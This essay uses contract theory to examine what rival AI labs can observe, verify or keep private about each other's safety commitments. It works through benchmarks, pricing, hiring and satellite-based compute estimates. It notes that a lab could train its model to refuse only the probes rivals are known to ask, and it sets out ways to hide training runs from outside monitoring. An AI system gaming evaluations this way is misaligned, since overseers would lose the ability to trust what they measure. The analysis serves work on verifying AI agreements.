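# What rival AI labs can see, prove or hide about each other, and which safety terms each kind of fact can support

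## What makes a fact about a rival lab observable, verifiable or private?

The leaders of a handful of companies competing to train the most capable AI models have begun to talk about slowing down together. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the industry should pace its development of new models. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Competition among these companies has helped drive the technology forward, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Any of them could slow down alone, but it would probably fall behind if the others carried on. So each would want to know whether the others were keeping their word.

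How well a lab can tell whether a rival is keeping a promise depends on which facts the promise concerns. The lab can work out some facts from outside. The rival could prove others if it had to, and some will stay private. Economists who study contracts have long distinguished between what the parties to a deal can see and what they can prove to a court. That distinction is useful here, with one adjustment.

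### Some vocabulary

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A *pact* is a safety agreement among these labs, and a *term* is one of its clauses. The *decider* is whoever rules on a breach, such as a court, regulator, auditor or panel. *Pacing* means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

*Compute* is the computing work AI chips do, measured in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. Training has two main stages: *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and *reinforcement learning*, in which it learns from rewards for completed tasks. *Pretraining loss*, also called *log-perplexity*, measures how badly the model, after pretraining, predicts text held out of its training, so lower is better. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Internal deployment* is a lab's use of a model in its own work, often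 before or without a public release. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. In Amodei's proposal, this means an office, an access badge and a company laptop.

### Seeing a breach and proving it

Lind and Nyström (2007), in *“Observable” and “verifiable”*, discuss an example from the economics literature. A professor hires two teachers with similar backgrounds to give the same course to two groups of students, and by the end of term is sure that one worked much harder than the other. The professor may have noticed that the harder-working teacher wrote new handouts and kept asking colleagues about the course over coffee. The other teacher reused last year's handouts, took an exam that the professor recognised from another university's website, and talked about research and hobbies over coffee. The professor keeps the first teacher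 and dismisses the second, who complains of discrimination. The professor can easily show the handouts to an outsider, but can't show what was said over coffee unless somebody wrote it down. Economists would say that the teachers' effort was *observable* to the people involved but not, or not fully, *verifiable* by a court.

The standard model of this gap is in Hart and Moore (1988), *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*. Its set-up appeared earlier in Hart and Moore (1985), a working paper of the same title. A buyer and a seller sign a contract for the later sale of one unit of a good. Before the sale date, both learn the good's value to the buyer, $v$, and the seller's cost of supplying it, $c$. Trade makes sense whenever $v \geq c$, and ideally the contract would set a price that depends on $v$ and $c$. But the court cannot observe either number. In a dispute, it can establish whether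 the good changed hands, how much the buyer paid, and what certain letters between them said.

Leave the letters aside for a moment. Then the contract can name only two prices: $p_1$, which the buyer owes if trade happens, and $p_0$, which the buyer owes if it doesn't. Either side can walk away, so at these prices trade happens only if

$$v \geq p_1 - p_0 \geq c.$$

Suppose the contract sets a price of $p_1 = 80$ if the good is traded and $p_0 = 0$ if it is not. If the good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60, they trade and both gain. If the seller's cost rises to 90, trade is still worthwhile because the buyer values the good at 100, but the seller would lose 10 at the agreed price and so refuses. The buyer knows why, but the court sees only that no trade took place, and in the model it cannot tell whether the seller refused to supply the good or the buyer refused to accept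 it. The court therefore could not enforce a clause such as "the price rises to 95 if the seller's cost reaches 90".

The two of them can still renegotiate, and in the model they do: the buyer raises the price to 90 and trade goes ahead. So the court's ignorance doesn't stop people from doing business. It limits what they can *promise* each other in advance, and that hurts when one side has already spent money relying on the promise. (Maskin and Tirole later designed a procedure that would, in theory, let a court enforce facts that only the parties can see, though Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, knew of no contract that used it.)

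The parties may be unable to show a court what happened, but they may also face an earlier obstacle, which is saying in the contract what they care about. Hart and Moore rely on this second obstacle. The events that determine $v$ and $c$ might include exchange rates, a strike, or the threat of a war, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Hart later gives the example of a power plant that needs "pure" coal and signs a long contract with a mine without knowing which of many possible impurities will matter. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, makes the corresponding point about research, where the parties can describe an innovation only once it exists, because the purpose of the work is to find out what it looks like.

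AI labs face both obstacles. "Adequate safety testing" has the same defect as "pure coal". Two labs could agree afterward that a round of testing was a sham, yet have no wording in their pact that would let whoever judges a dispute rule that it was.

### Two questions, four answers

In Hart and Moore's model, the buyer and seller both know $v$ and $c$, and only the court does not. They deliberately treat the case where one party lacks information as a separate problem, but that is mostly the problem rival labs face. Lab A does not work alongside Lab B the way the professor works alongside the teachers, and much of Lab B's work happens in buildings that Lab A's staff will never enter.

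Whether the rival can tell and whether a decider can check are therefore separate questions, and any combination of answers can occur. The entries below are made-up examples.

| | A decider can check it | A decider cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival can tell** | The date on which Lab B released a model | Lab B has shelved a large project, which Lab A's managers gather from hints in job interviews |
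| **The rival cannot tell** | The contents of Lab B's test records, which an auditor reads under a confidentiality agreement | Why Lab B's chief executive decided to wait |

A fact is *observable* if a competitor can learn or infer it, whether or not the competitor could prove it to anyone (the table's top row). A fact is *verifiable* if someone can show it, to an agreed standard, to an outsider who decides whether a lab kept a term (the left-hand column). A fact is *private* if only the lab knows it and no outsider can learn it without the lab's help (the bottom right-hand cell). These three words are enough for most purposes, but they simplify the table, and the groups overlap. A release date, for example, is both observable and verifiable.

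The simplification mostly hides cases in the bottom left-hand cell, where a fact is verifiable but the rival lab can't observe it. In the contract models, both parties know everything relevant, so they already know any fact a court could establish. A lab could easily be unaware of such a fact about its rival. For example, an auditor might read Lab B's test records, confirm that the tests took place, and tell Lab A only that "Lab B complied". The records are then verifiable, but Lab A has seen only the verdict. How useful the verdict is to Lab A depends on how far it trusts the auditor, which is separate from how good the records are.

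The same records were private before the auditor arrived. Their label changed because "private" depends on what can be learned without the lab's help, and here the lab helped. Whether a fact is observable, verifiable or private therefore depends on who may look at what, which a pact can change.

We treat the two questions separately because labs could have two different reasons to keep a term. A lab keeps a *self-enforcing term* because the other labs would see a breach and stop cooperating, so no court has to be involved. A lab keeps an *enforceable term* because a decider can establish a breach and impose a penalty, even if the rival can't see the breach. A fact in the top right-hand cell, which a rival can see but a decider can't check, can support a self-enforcing term, but it can't support an enforceable one without some extra device.

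### Verifiability comes in degrees

Legal scholars object to treating "can a decider check?" as a yes-or-no question, as this section has so far, and Lind and Nyström, who review their criticism, agree. Courts regularly rule on phrases such as "best effort" and "good faith", which an economist might class as unverifiable. A court needs only evidence that makes one account more probable than another, and how *much* more probable depends on the kind of case. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court weighs both sides' evidence and decides on the balance of probabilities.

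Whether a document verifies a breach depends on the standard of proof that the pact sets and on how likely the decider thought a breach was beforehand. Suppose a decider starts out thinking it equally likely that Lab B broke a term or kept it, and then a document turns up that is four times as likely to exist if Lab B broke the term. The decider should now put the chance of a breach at 80%, which is enough for a civil court but far from enough for a criminal one. If the decider had started at 10%, the same document would raise the chance to about 31%, and Lab B would win under either standard.

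Whether a fact can be proved also depends on whether there is a record of it. Hart and Moore compare two postal systems in their model. With ordinary mail, a party who receives an inconvenient letter can deny that it came. Denial is impossible with telegrams, because an honest telegraph company keeps a record of what it delivered. The best contract the parties can write is very different in the two cases, even though nothing else differs. Similarly, a lab could tell its rival about a coming release by telephone or by lodging a dated notice with a third party. Both methods pass on the same information, but only the notice makes the disclosure easy to prove.

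Whether a fact is verifiable also depends on cost. The parties can work out precise terms at the start that are easy to check, or write vague terms and accept that a dispute will be expensive. Lind and Nyström argue that the professor could have made the teachers' effort verifiable in court at no great expense, by keeping computer log files and recording conversations on the premises. They say that, in general, facts the parties can see are unverifiable only when the parties have decided, as the professor did, that verification isn't worth the expense.

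This seems right as far as it goes, because anything Lab A sees, it sees by means of something that can usually be kept on file. But the example makes verification look easier than it is. The professor's university can put cameras in its own building, whereas Lab A would need the consent of Lab B, which would weigh the value of the pact against the risk of leaking trade secrets to its closest competitors. A monitoring system could be "technically feasible and cheap to install" and still be one that no lab would ever accept. The argument also covers only facts that the parties can already see, so it is of little use to a lab that sees nothing to begin with.

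Dimitri (2018), in *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts*, holds the court to a higher standard than the parties. A party only has to recognise what happened, while a court has to reach the right conclusion and give a sound reason for it. In Dimitri's example, two people bet on tomorrow's weather, and one pays if it rains while the other pays if it snows. The court learns that there was some sun and thunder, and that the streets and nearly everyone in them were wet. The court should conclude that it rained, but should not cite the sunshine as its reason. It must also handle weather the bet didn't cover. If the day was only very humid, and one party insists that humidity is rain, the court has to recognise that no money is due.

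Dimitri concludes that a court can do this properly only if it processes information at least as well as the parties do. That standard would be hard for a judge to meet in a dispute about training records. A technical panel would understand more of the evidence, but expertise isn't the only concern. In discussing why governments grant patents instead of paying inventors a prize set by a judge, Tirole notes that the judge might be incompetent, have too little incentive to become informed, or collude with one of the sides. An auditor whose next contract depends on the labs it audits could be competent and still collude with one of them.

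### What counts as evidence

If verifiability depends on evidence, it helps to define evidence. Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence disclosure and verifiability*, give a definition simple enough to use as a test. They point out that a court responds to what the parties choose to present, rather than to the facts themselves. They therefore model evidence as documents, broadly defined to include testimony and physical objects, and ask which documents can exist in which circumstances.

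Bull and Watson give the example of a loan. If the debtor repaid it, there may be a receipt and a cancelled cheque, which could not exist otherwise. If the debtor did not repay it, the creditor may have a notice from the bank that the cheque bounced. Whether or not the debtor repaid, each side can also find a friend to testify in its favour. Bull and Watson call the friends' testimony *cheap*, meaning that it is available in every case. The receipt, cancelled cheque and bank notice are *hard evidence* because each exists in some cases and not in others.

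The test, then, is this: a claim is provable if some document can exist when the claim is true and cannot exist when it is false. A lab's statement that it takes safety seriously fails, because a lab that did not would issue it too. So does any record that the lab could write up afterwards. Bull and Watson's documents simply exist or don't, and Hart and Moore assume outright that nobody can forge a message. Drop that assumption and a good deal of hard evidence turns cheap, since a log that Lab B can edit at leisure is available to it in every case. (Bond (2006), in *Are cheap talk and hard evidence both needed in the courtroom?*, finds an exception to the rule that cheap statements add nothing. They can matter if the court is also able to impose outcomes that leave everybody worse off.)

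It also matters who holds the document. Whether to present it is the holder's own decision, which nobody else can take for them, as Watson and Bull (2004) stress in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*. In symbols, let $D_i(a)$ be the set of documents that party $i$ can present if $a$ is what happened. Party $i$ can *positively distinguish* $a$ from $b$ if $D_i(a)$ contains a document that is missing from $D_i(b)$. Bull and Watson's main theorem, for two parties and a court that can only move money between them, says that a contract can give party 1 more money in $a$ than in $b$ if and only if at least one of the following holds:

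- party 1 can positively distinguish $a$ from $b$;
- party 2 can positively distinguish $b$ from $a$.

This is because people disclose documents that help them and withhold documents that hurt them. Suppose a pact fines Lab B for a secret training run, and the only trace of such a run is a file on Lab B's own servers. The file is hard evidence, but a clause that fines Lab B if the file comes to light achieves nothing, because Lab B will not disclose it. Under the theorem, the fine cannot work, because Lab B has no document that exists only if it complied and Lab A has none that exists only if Lab B cheated.

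Bull and Watson show that the problem would go away if each side could force the other to disclose every document it has, since each would in effect have copies of the other's documents. They also explain why such disclosure is hard to enforce. If the decider orders Lab B to hand over the file and Lab B replies that there is no such file, the decider cannot tell whether this is true without already knowing whether the run took place.

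One solution is to penalise Lab B unless it produces a document that exists only if it complied. Courts sometimes do this. In *State v. Simons*, which Bull and Watson cite, the state accused Simons of selling spirits without a licence but offered no evidence that there was no licence. The court held that Simons's failure to produce one was enough evidence that none existed. A missing document can therefore count as evidence, though American courts generally give it less weight than a document that someone has produced. The inference is sound only if someone who had complied would have both the document and a reason to show it, as a licensed trader facing a conviction would.

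### Why it is harder to prove that nothing happened

Simons's licence is a convenient case because a standard document shows compliance. Many promises that labs might make to each other are promises *not* to do something, and these rarely come with such a document. Suppose Lab B claims that it trained no model above a certain size this year. A log of one large run would refute the claim, but proving it requires a document that could not exist if there had been such a run. The obvious candidates all fail this test. A list of Lab B's runs could omit one without looking incomplete, and an employee could truthfully swear to having seen no such run if it took place in another building.

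A complete account of something that every large run must use, such as chip time or electricity, would pass the test if whoever keeps it cannot drop entries. If the account covers all of the chip time and none of it went to a large run, then there was no large run. But somebody still has to prove a negative, which is that Lab B could not have used any chips outside the account, including rented ones. That may be easier to prove than the absence of a large run, since chips are physical objects that somebody sold and somebody installed.

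Under Bull and Watson's theory, if a lab holds one document when it has complied and a different one when it hasn't, a contract can deter it from staying silent by punishing it severely for producing neither. A pact could create these conditions by requiring every lab to keep a certain log, in a form it cannot alter, whatever it does with its chips. The decider would then know that the log exists, and a lab that claimed not to have it would be in breach.

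### A delayed release, taken apart

Lab B might well say that it delayed a release to do safety testing, and the members of a pact on pacing might want to reward it for doing so. That statement contains several claims, which fall into different groups.

The first fact is that time passed between one release and the next. Lab A can see this and can prove it with the two public announcements, so it is both observable and verifiable.

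An eight-month gap between models is a delay only if Lab B had planned a shorter one. Outsiders can't see Lab B's internal schedule, and Lab B could rewrite it afterwards to make any date look late. If Lab B had filed the schedule with a third party beforehand, it could prove the delay. Even then, a lab that expects credit for delays has a reason to file an optimistic schedule.

The next claim is that testing took place during the gap. A dated report from an outside evaluator, identifying the model and the tests, would be good evidence, because an honest evaluator would not have written it if nobody had run them. A summary by Lab B's own staff is much weaker, since they could write one whether or not the testing happened. The testing may therefore be verifiable, depending on who did it and what records they kept. Lab A might see none of it, which would put this claim in the table cell for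 facts that a decider can check but the rival cannot observe. Whether the testing was any *good* is a separate question, which raises the problem of describing "pure coal" again.

The last phrase, "in order to", is about Lab B's reason for waiting, which is about as private as a fact can get. Lab B may have waited because of the tests, or it may have been short of chips or had a marketing department that preferred the autumn, and run the tests in the meantime. It is hard to think of a document that would exist only in the first case. Anybody can write an internal email saying "we are holding the release until the tests are done", and a lab that knows the pact rewards this reason has a strong motive to write one. There may not even be a single reason to document, since several people took part in the decision and may have wanted to wait for different reasons.

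Lab B's conduct can provide some evidence of why it delayed the release, just as courts look at conduct when they rule on whether someone acted in good faith. If Lab B had the model ready, with servers reserved and customers waiting, and released it the day after the last test came back clean, safety testing becomes a more believable explanation than a shortage of chips. However, most of this conduct took place inside Lab B, so a decider would learn of it largely from Lab B. Having signed the pact, Lab B would also know in advance which pattern of conduct the decider was going to look for.

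## What can a competitor infer from outside?

Lab A can learn a good deal about Lab B without asking it. Lab A can buy access to Lab B's models and test them. Lab B also publishes prices, advertises jobs, loses staff to other companies and runs its chips in buildings that are visible in satellite images. Very little of this shows directly whether Lab B kept a safety promise, so Lab A has to infer it, and one weak step in the inference makes the conclusion unreliable.

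### Model releases and benchmark scores

A release is the easiest signal to read. When Lab B releases a model, Lab A knows the date, and its staff can run the model on a *benchmark* (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) the same day. They infer the model's capability from its scores and Lab B's rate of progress from a series of releases.

A single benchmark is a poor guide to a model's ability, because it covers a limited range of difficulty and the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they have no tests in common. In November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record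 score of 174, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level.

The scores have a margin of error. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. By Epoch's estimate the best score has been rising about 14 points a year, so a range of seven points is worth about six months of progress. If a pact asked Lab B to slow down by three months, Lab A could not tell from one score whether it had. (Epoch rebuilt the index on a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026 to justify these ranges better, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.)

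Models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR, which measures how long a task a model can finish on its own, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

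The delay is a bigger problem for a rival than the error. Lab A learns what Lab B's model can do when Lab B releases it, which may be long after Lab B started using it. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores for some of its unreleased models, on its own version of Epoch's index. An internal model from September scored 181.8, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by then, scored 179.4. So in early December, a competitor judging Anthropic by its public models was underestimating what the company had had since September.

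Lab B could make itself look slower than it is, but doing so through its product would be expensive. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that a lab can lower its capability score only by selling a worse product or by lying about it. It would be cheaper for Lab B to keep its better model for itself and release it later. Public scores therefore give Lab A only a lower bound on Lab B's capability.

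A rival can also learn little from scores about how Lab B produced the model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning with large gains of this kind. A rival with only the scores would have seen steady progress but could not have told which stage of training produced it.

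### Prices, speed and behaviour

A competitor can also estimate the size of Lab B's model from its prices, though this takes more steps. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, explained part of his reasoning in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Models read and write text in short pieces called *tokens*, and labs charge by the token. The competitor subtracts a guess at Lab B's profit margin from the price to get the cost of processing one token, then divides that by the cost of running a chip to get the chip time per token. With a guess at how much of the chip's capacity Lab B uses, the competitor can convert that time into a number of operations, and from that estimate the model's size.

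The last step goes from size to training compute. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and many models use only some of them (the active ones) for any given token. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule: processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes three times as many. If the model has $N$ active parameters and Lab B trained it on $D$ tokens, the training compute is

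$$C \approx 6ND = 6rN^2,$$

where $r = D/N$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and that $r$ was 120. That gives about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

Because $N$ is squared, errors early in the chain of estimates grow. Nesov assumed that Anthropic used 60–70% of its chips' capacity when serving customers. If the true figure were half that, the same price would imply a model half the size, and so a quarter of the training compute. The price is public as soon as Lab B posts it, though the training it reflects may have ended months before. The price is also easy to distort, since Lab B can sell below cost to win customers, or charge more than it needs to because customers will pay.

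A competitor can't reliably infer a model's size from its speed either. A model that writes quickly may be small, or Lab B may be running a large one on more chips with fewer users per chip.

How a rival's public model behaves is more useful for safety. Lab A can ask Lab B's model for help with a weapon, see whether it refuses, and try to persuade it to comply. Lab A observes the result directly, but only for the public version. Lab B could run the same model internally with its safeguards off. If Lab B knows which questions its rivals ask, it can also train the model to refuse those.

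### Hiring and departures

Lab A can learn about Lab B's plans early from its job adverts, because a lab usually recruits for a project before it gets under way. If Lab B advertises for twenty chip engineers, it is probably designing a chip. Staff lists on professional networking sites give rough team sizes, and Epoch AI includes staffing in its public data on AI companies.

Headcount is only a rough guide to effort, though. A "safety" team at one lab may do work that another lab calls product testing, and Lab B can rename a team without changing what anyone does. Headcount also becomes less informative as models take over some of the research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development, which no staff list includes, took about 12% of its research compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute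 in July*.

Bull and Watson would call a job advert weak evidence, since Lab B can post one whether or not it means to fill the job. A resignation is stronger evidence because the person gave up a salary, and they may explain why. Staff accounts are also one of the few outside signals that directly concern safety practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that leading companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety, gave "safety culture and processes" a lower priority and suppressed whistleblowers.

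The last of those reports suggests how Lab B can distort the signal, by binding its staff to silence or penalising them for speaking. People who leave may also exaggerate problems because they have a grievance or now work for a competitor. They know only the part of the lab they worked in, and their accounts come late, often after the decision that prompted them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as ways for states to check on each other. They find these methods relatively simple but of unclear effectiveness, because so much depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

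### Chips, buildings and electricity

Computing hardware is harder to hide than anything discussed so far. A competitor can count it in two ways, by tracking manufacturers' chip sales or by looking at the buildings where the chips end up.

Computing power is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch works out the total from company accounts and analysts' estimates. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch's Josh You, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equal in computing power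 to about 2 million H100s, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

These sales figures are totals for the world or for a manufacturer, but Lab A wants a figure for Lab B. Sales data mostly identify the companies that buy chips, which are often not the labs that use them. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies like these. Sales dates also don't show when chips enter use. Epoch assumes a gap of one quarter, but the commentator Ed Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, estimates that chips worth $200 billion or more are sitting in warehouses. If that is even roughly right, one quarter is too short for many of them.

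Data centre buildings give a better idea of which chips are running, and where. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find AI data centres from news reports, permits and satellite images. They look for a large electrical substation, rows of backup generators and extensive cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment shows how much power the chips can draw. The analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then convert the count into megawatts using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. To estimate the number of chips, they divide that figure by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server.

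One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From these, the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, the whole site has 237 megawatts of computing power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

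Epoch estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it sometimes makes larger errors. Its analysts once misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch's model does not apply to Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%.

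This signal can arrive before the chips do. Epoch AI's records for Meta's Hyperion site begin in December 2024, when it had no computing capacity, and project about 3.7 million H100-equivalents there in January 2028. That is three years' notice, although plans change and permits go out of date. A competitor also doesn't need to buy its own satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies.

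Lab B can't hide a gigawatt of cooling equipment, but it can spread its work over many smaller sites, and Epoch says its own coverage is weaker for sites below 100 megawatts. Lab B can also rent capacity at a site that other companies use. Epoch lists three users for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world: its owner SpaceXAI, the software company Cursor, and Anthropic. How users divide a site's capacity is often secret, and photographs don't show it.

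Renting can expose a lab's computing to a competitor, too. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which also belongs to SpaceXAI, another frontier lab. A landlord can usually read the electricity meter, so SpaceXAI may be able to learn things about Anthropic's computing that no satellite could detect.

### From a building to a training run

Suppose a pact forbids any training run above $10^{26}$ operations, and Lab A wants to check on Lab B from outside. A satellite image shows a new data centre, and Lab A estimates from the fans that its computing equipment draws about 145 megawatts. An H100 chip draws 700 watts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gives about 1,450 watts per chip. At that rate, 145 megawatts would power about 100,000 H100s.

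Each chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch puts the *utilisation* of large training runs, the share of peak speed they reach, at 30–50%. Take 40%. Suppose that Lab B trained one model on all of the chips for 90 days, each of 86,400 seconds. Then the run used

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

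operations, three times the limit. Lab A appears to have caught Lab B.

But Lab A saw only the building. It does not know when the run started or stopped, or what share of the chips Lab B gave to it, since Lab B also needs chips to serve customers and do experiments. Lab A took its utilisation figure from other people's models. The table varies the share, duration and utilisation within plausible limits.

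| Share of chips | Utilisation | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 25% | 40% | 90 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 30% | 90 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 50% | 90 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 40% | 30 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 40% | 120 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 25% | 30% | 30 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 50% | 120 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The same building is consistent with a run anywhere from a fifth of the limit to five times the limit. Utilisation, which Lab A can estimate from a typical range, adds only a factor of 1.7 to that spread. The share of chips used and the length of the run add a factor of four each, and Lab B can hide these two most easily. Epoch's chip count could be off by a factor of 1.4, which widens the range to between about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ and $7 \times 10^{26}$. An H100 also processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit ones, so using 8-bit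 numbers could double the top of the range.

So Lab A can't police a limit of $10^{26}$ operations this way. It could rule out a violation only if Lab B had fewer than about 19,000 chips, too few to break the limit even on the worst assumptions in the table. Frontier labs passed that number long ago. Epoch projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At 40% utilisation, with 8-bit numbers, a site of that size could do $10^{26}$ operations in 32 hours.

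The method is better for estimating the most computing a lab could have done. If Lab B has only 100,000 chips, it can't have done much more than $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in four months at 16-bit precision, whatever its managers claim. A pact with a limit far above that could rely on satellite images. But it is a large assumption that Lab B has no other chips, since Epoch's database covers only about half of the world's compute.

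States have long used remote monitoring in arms control, where it is called "national technical means". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses the term for methods that need little or no access to the other side. Cold War satellites could count the missile silos that treaties limited, but a data centre is only a place where a forbidden run might happen, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

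### Anthropic's December figure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to compare estimates of its training compute with its own account. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed the same figure on social media and confirmed that it included reinforcement learning.

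Epoch publishes many such estimates and is open about how rough they can be. It uses a lab's own figure where there is one. Otherwise its analysts prefer to count operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, as in the formula above. Without those figures, they can multiply the number of chips by time, as Lab A did with Lab B's data centre. Frontier labs often publish too little for either method.

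The remaining option is to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, analysts fit a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then read off the compute that matches the score of the model they are studying. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch gives each of its estimates one of three grades. It expects the true value to fall, 90% of the time, within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training. A speculative estimate would have to exceed $3 \times 10^{27}$ for its whole range to lie above a limit of $10^{26}$. Epoch's overview of its findings lists the largest known training run, for the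 model Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$.

Wide ranges alone would produce estimates that were too low about as often as too high, but Kaplan complains that they were mostly too high. A flaw in the benchmark method could cause this. The method assumes that the lab needs as much compute to reach a given score as the older models on the curve did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, so a curve fitted to models a year older could overstate the compute by about six times. Epoch's analysts try to use only models of similar efficiency, but that requires knowing how efficient the lab's algorithms are, which a secretive lab doesn't disclose. Kaplan's explanation is consistent with this flaw. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he says algorithms have improved so fast that training compute has become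 a poor guide to capability.

Nesov revised his estimate soon afterwards, in reply to backslashN, who feared that the disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The prices he had started from were still the same, so the assumptions had to change. He now guesses that Anthropic gets about 40% out of its chips when serving customers, that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and that Anthropic trained them on 60 tokens per parameter instead of 120. Put into the formula, these give

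$$6 \times 60 \times (4.5 \times 10^{11})^2 \approx 7 \times 10^{25},$$

about a quarter of the old figure and below $10^{26}$. He also thinks that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which take about twice as long, so his estimate of the hardware only halves, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

Before the disclosure, a rival had little reason to prefer the assumptions that imply a run at three times the limit to those that imply a run under it. Nesov called the numbers guesses.

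The disclosure covers only "most" models. Nesov points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than $10^{26}$, and a competitor would most want to know about those. A competitor also can't check the figure from outside. It is cheap evidence in Bull and Watson's sense, and it helps Anthropic's existing case for a lower compute threshold in regulation, which the company has been making since June 2026, according to 机器之心.

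Anthropic's total spending would not show how it used its compute either. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. On the assumptions used for Lab B, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 a chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest could have gone on experiments, serving customers or several more runs of the same size.

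### Resources and products, but little about practice

From outside, Lab A can get a fair idea of Lab B's resources and finished products, but most safety practice happens between those two stages and is harder to see. Satellite images can't show whether chips are running a safety experiment or training the next model. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up a lab's own research.

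Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute during the same week in July. Outsiders can see how Anthropic divides its compute only because the company chose to publish such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If Lab B had a similar share and cut it to 3%, its buildings and chip orders wouldn't change, and its prices probably wouldn't either. Its next model might even score higher. Lab A would most likely hear about the cut from a former employee.

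## What do legal filings and mandatory reports prove?

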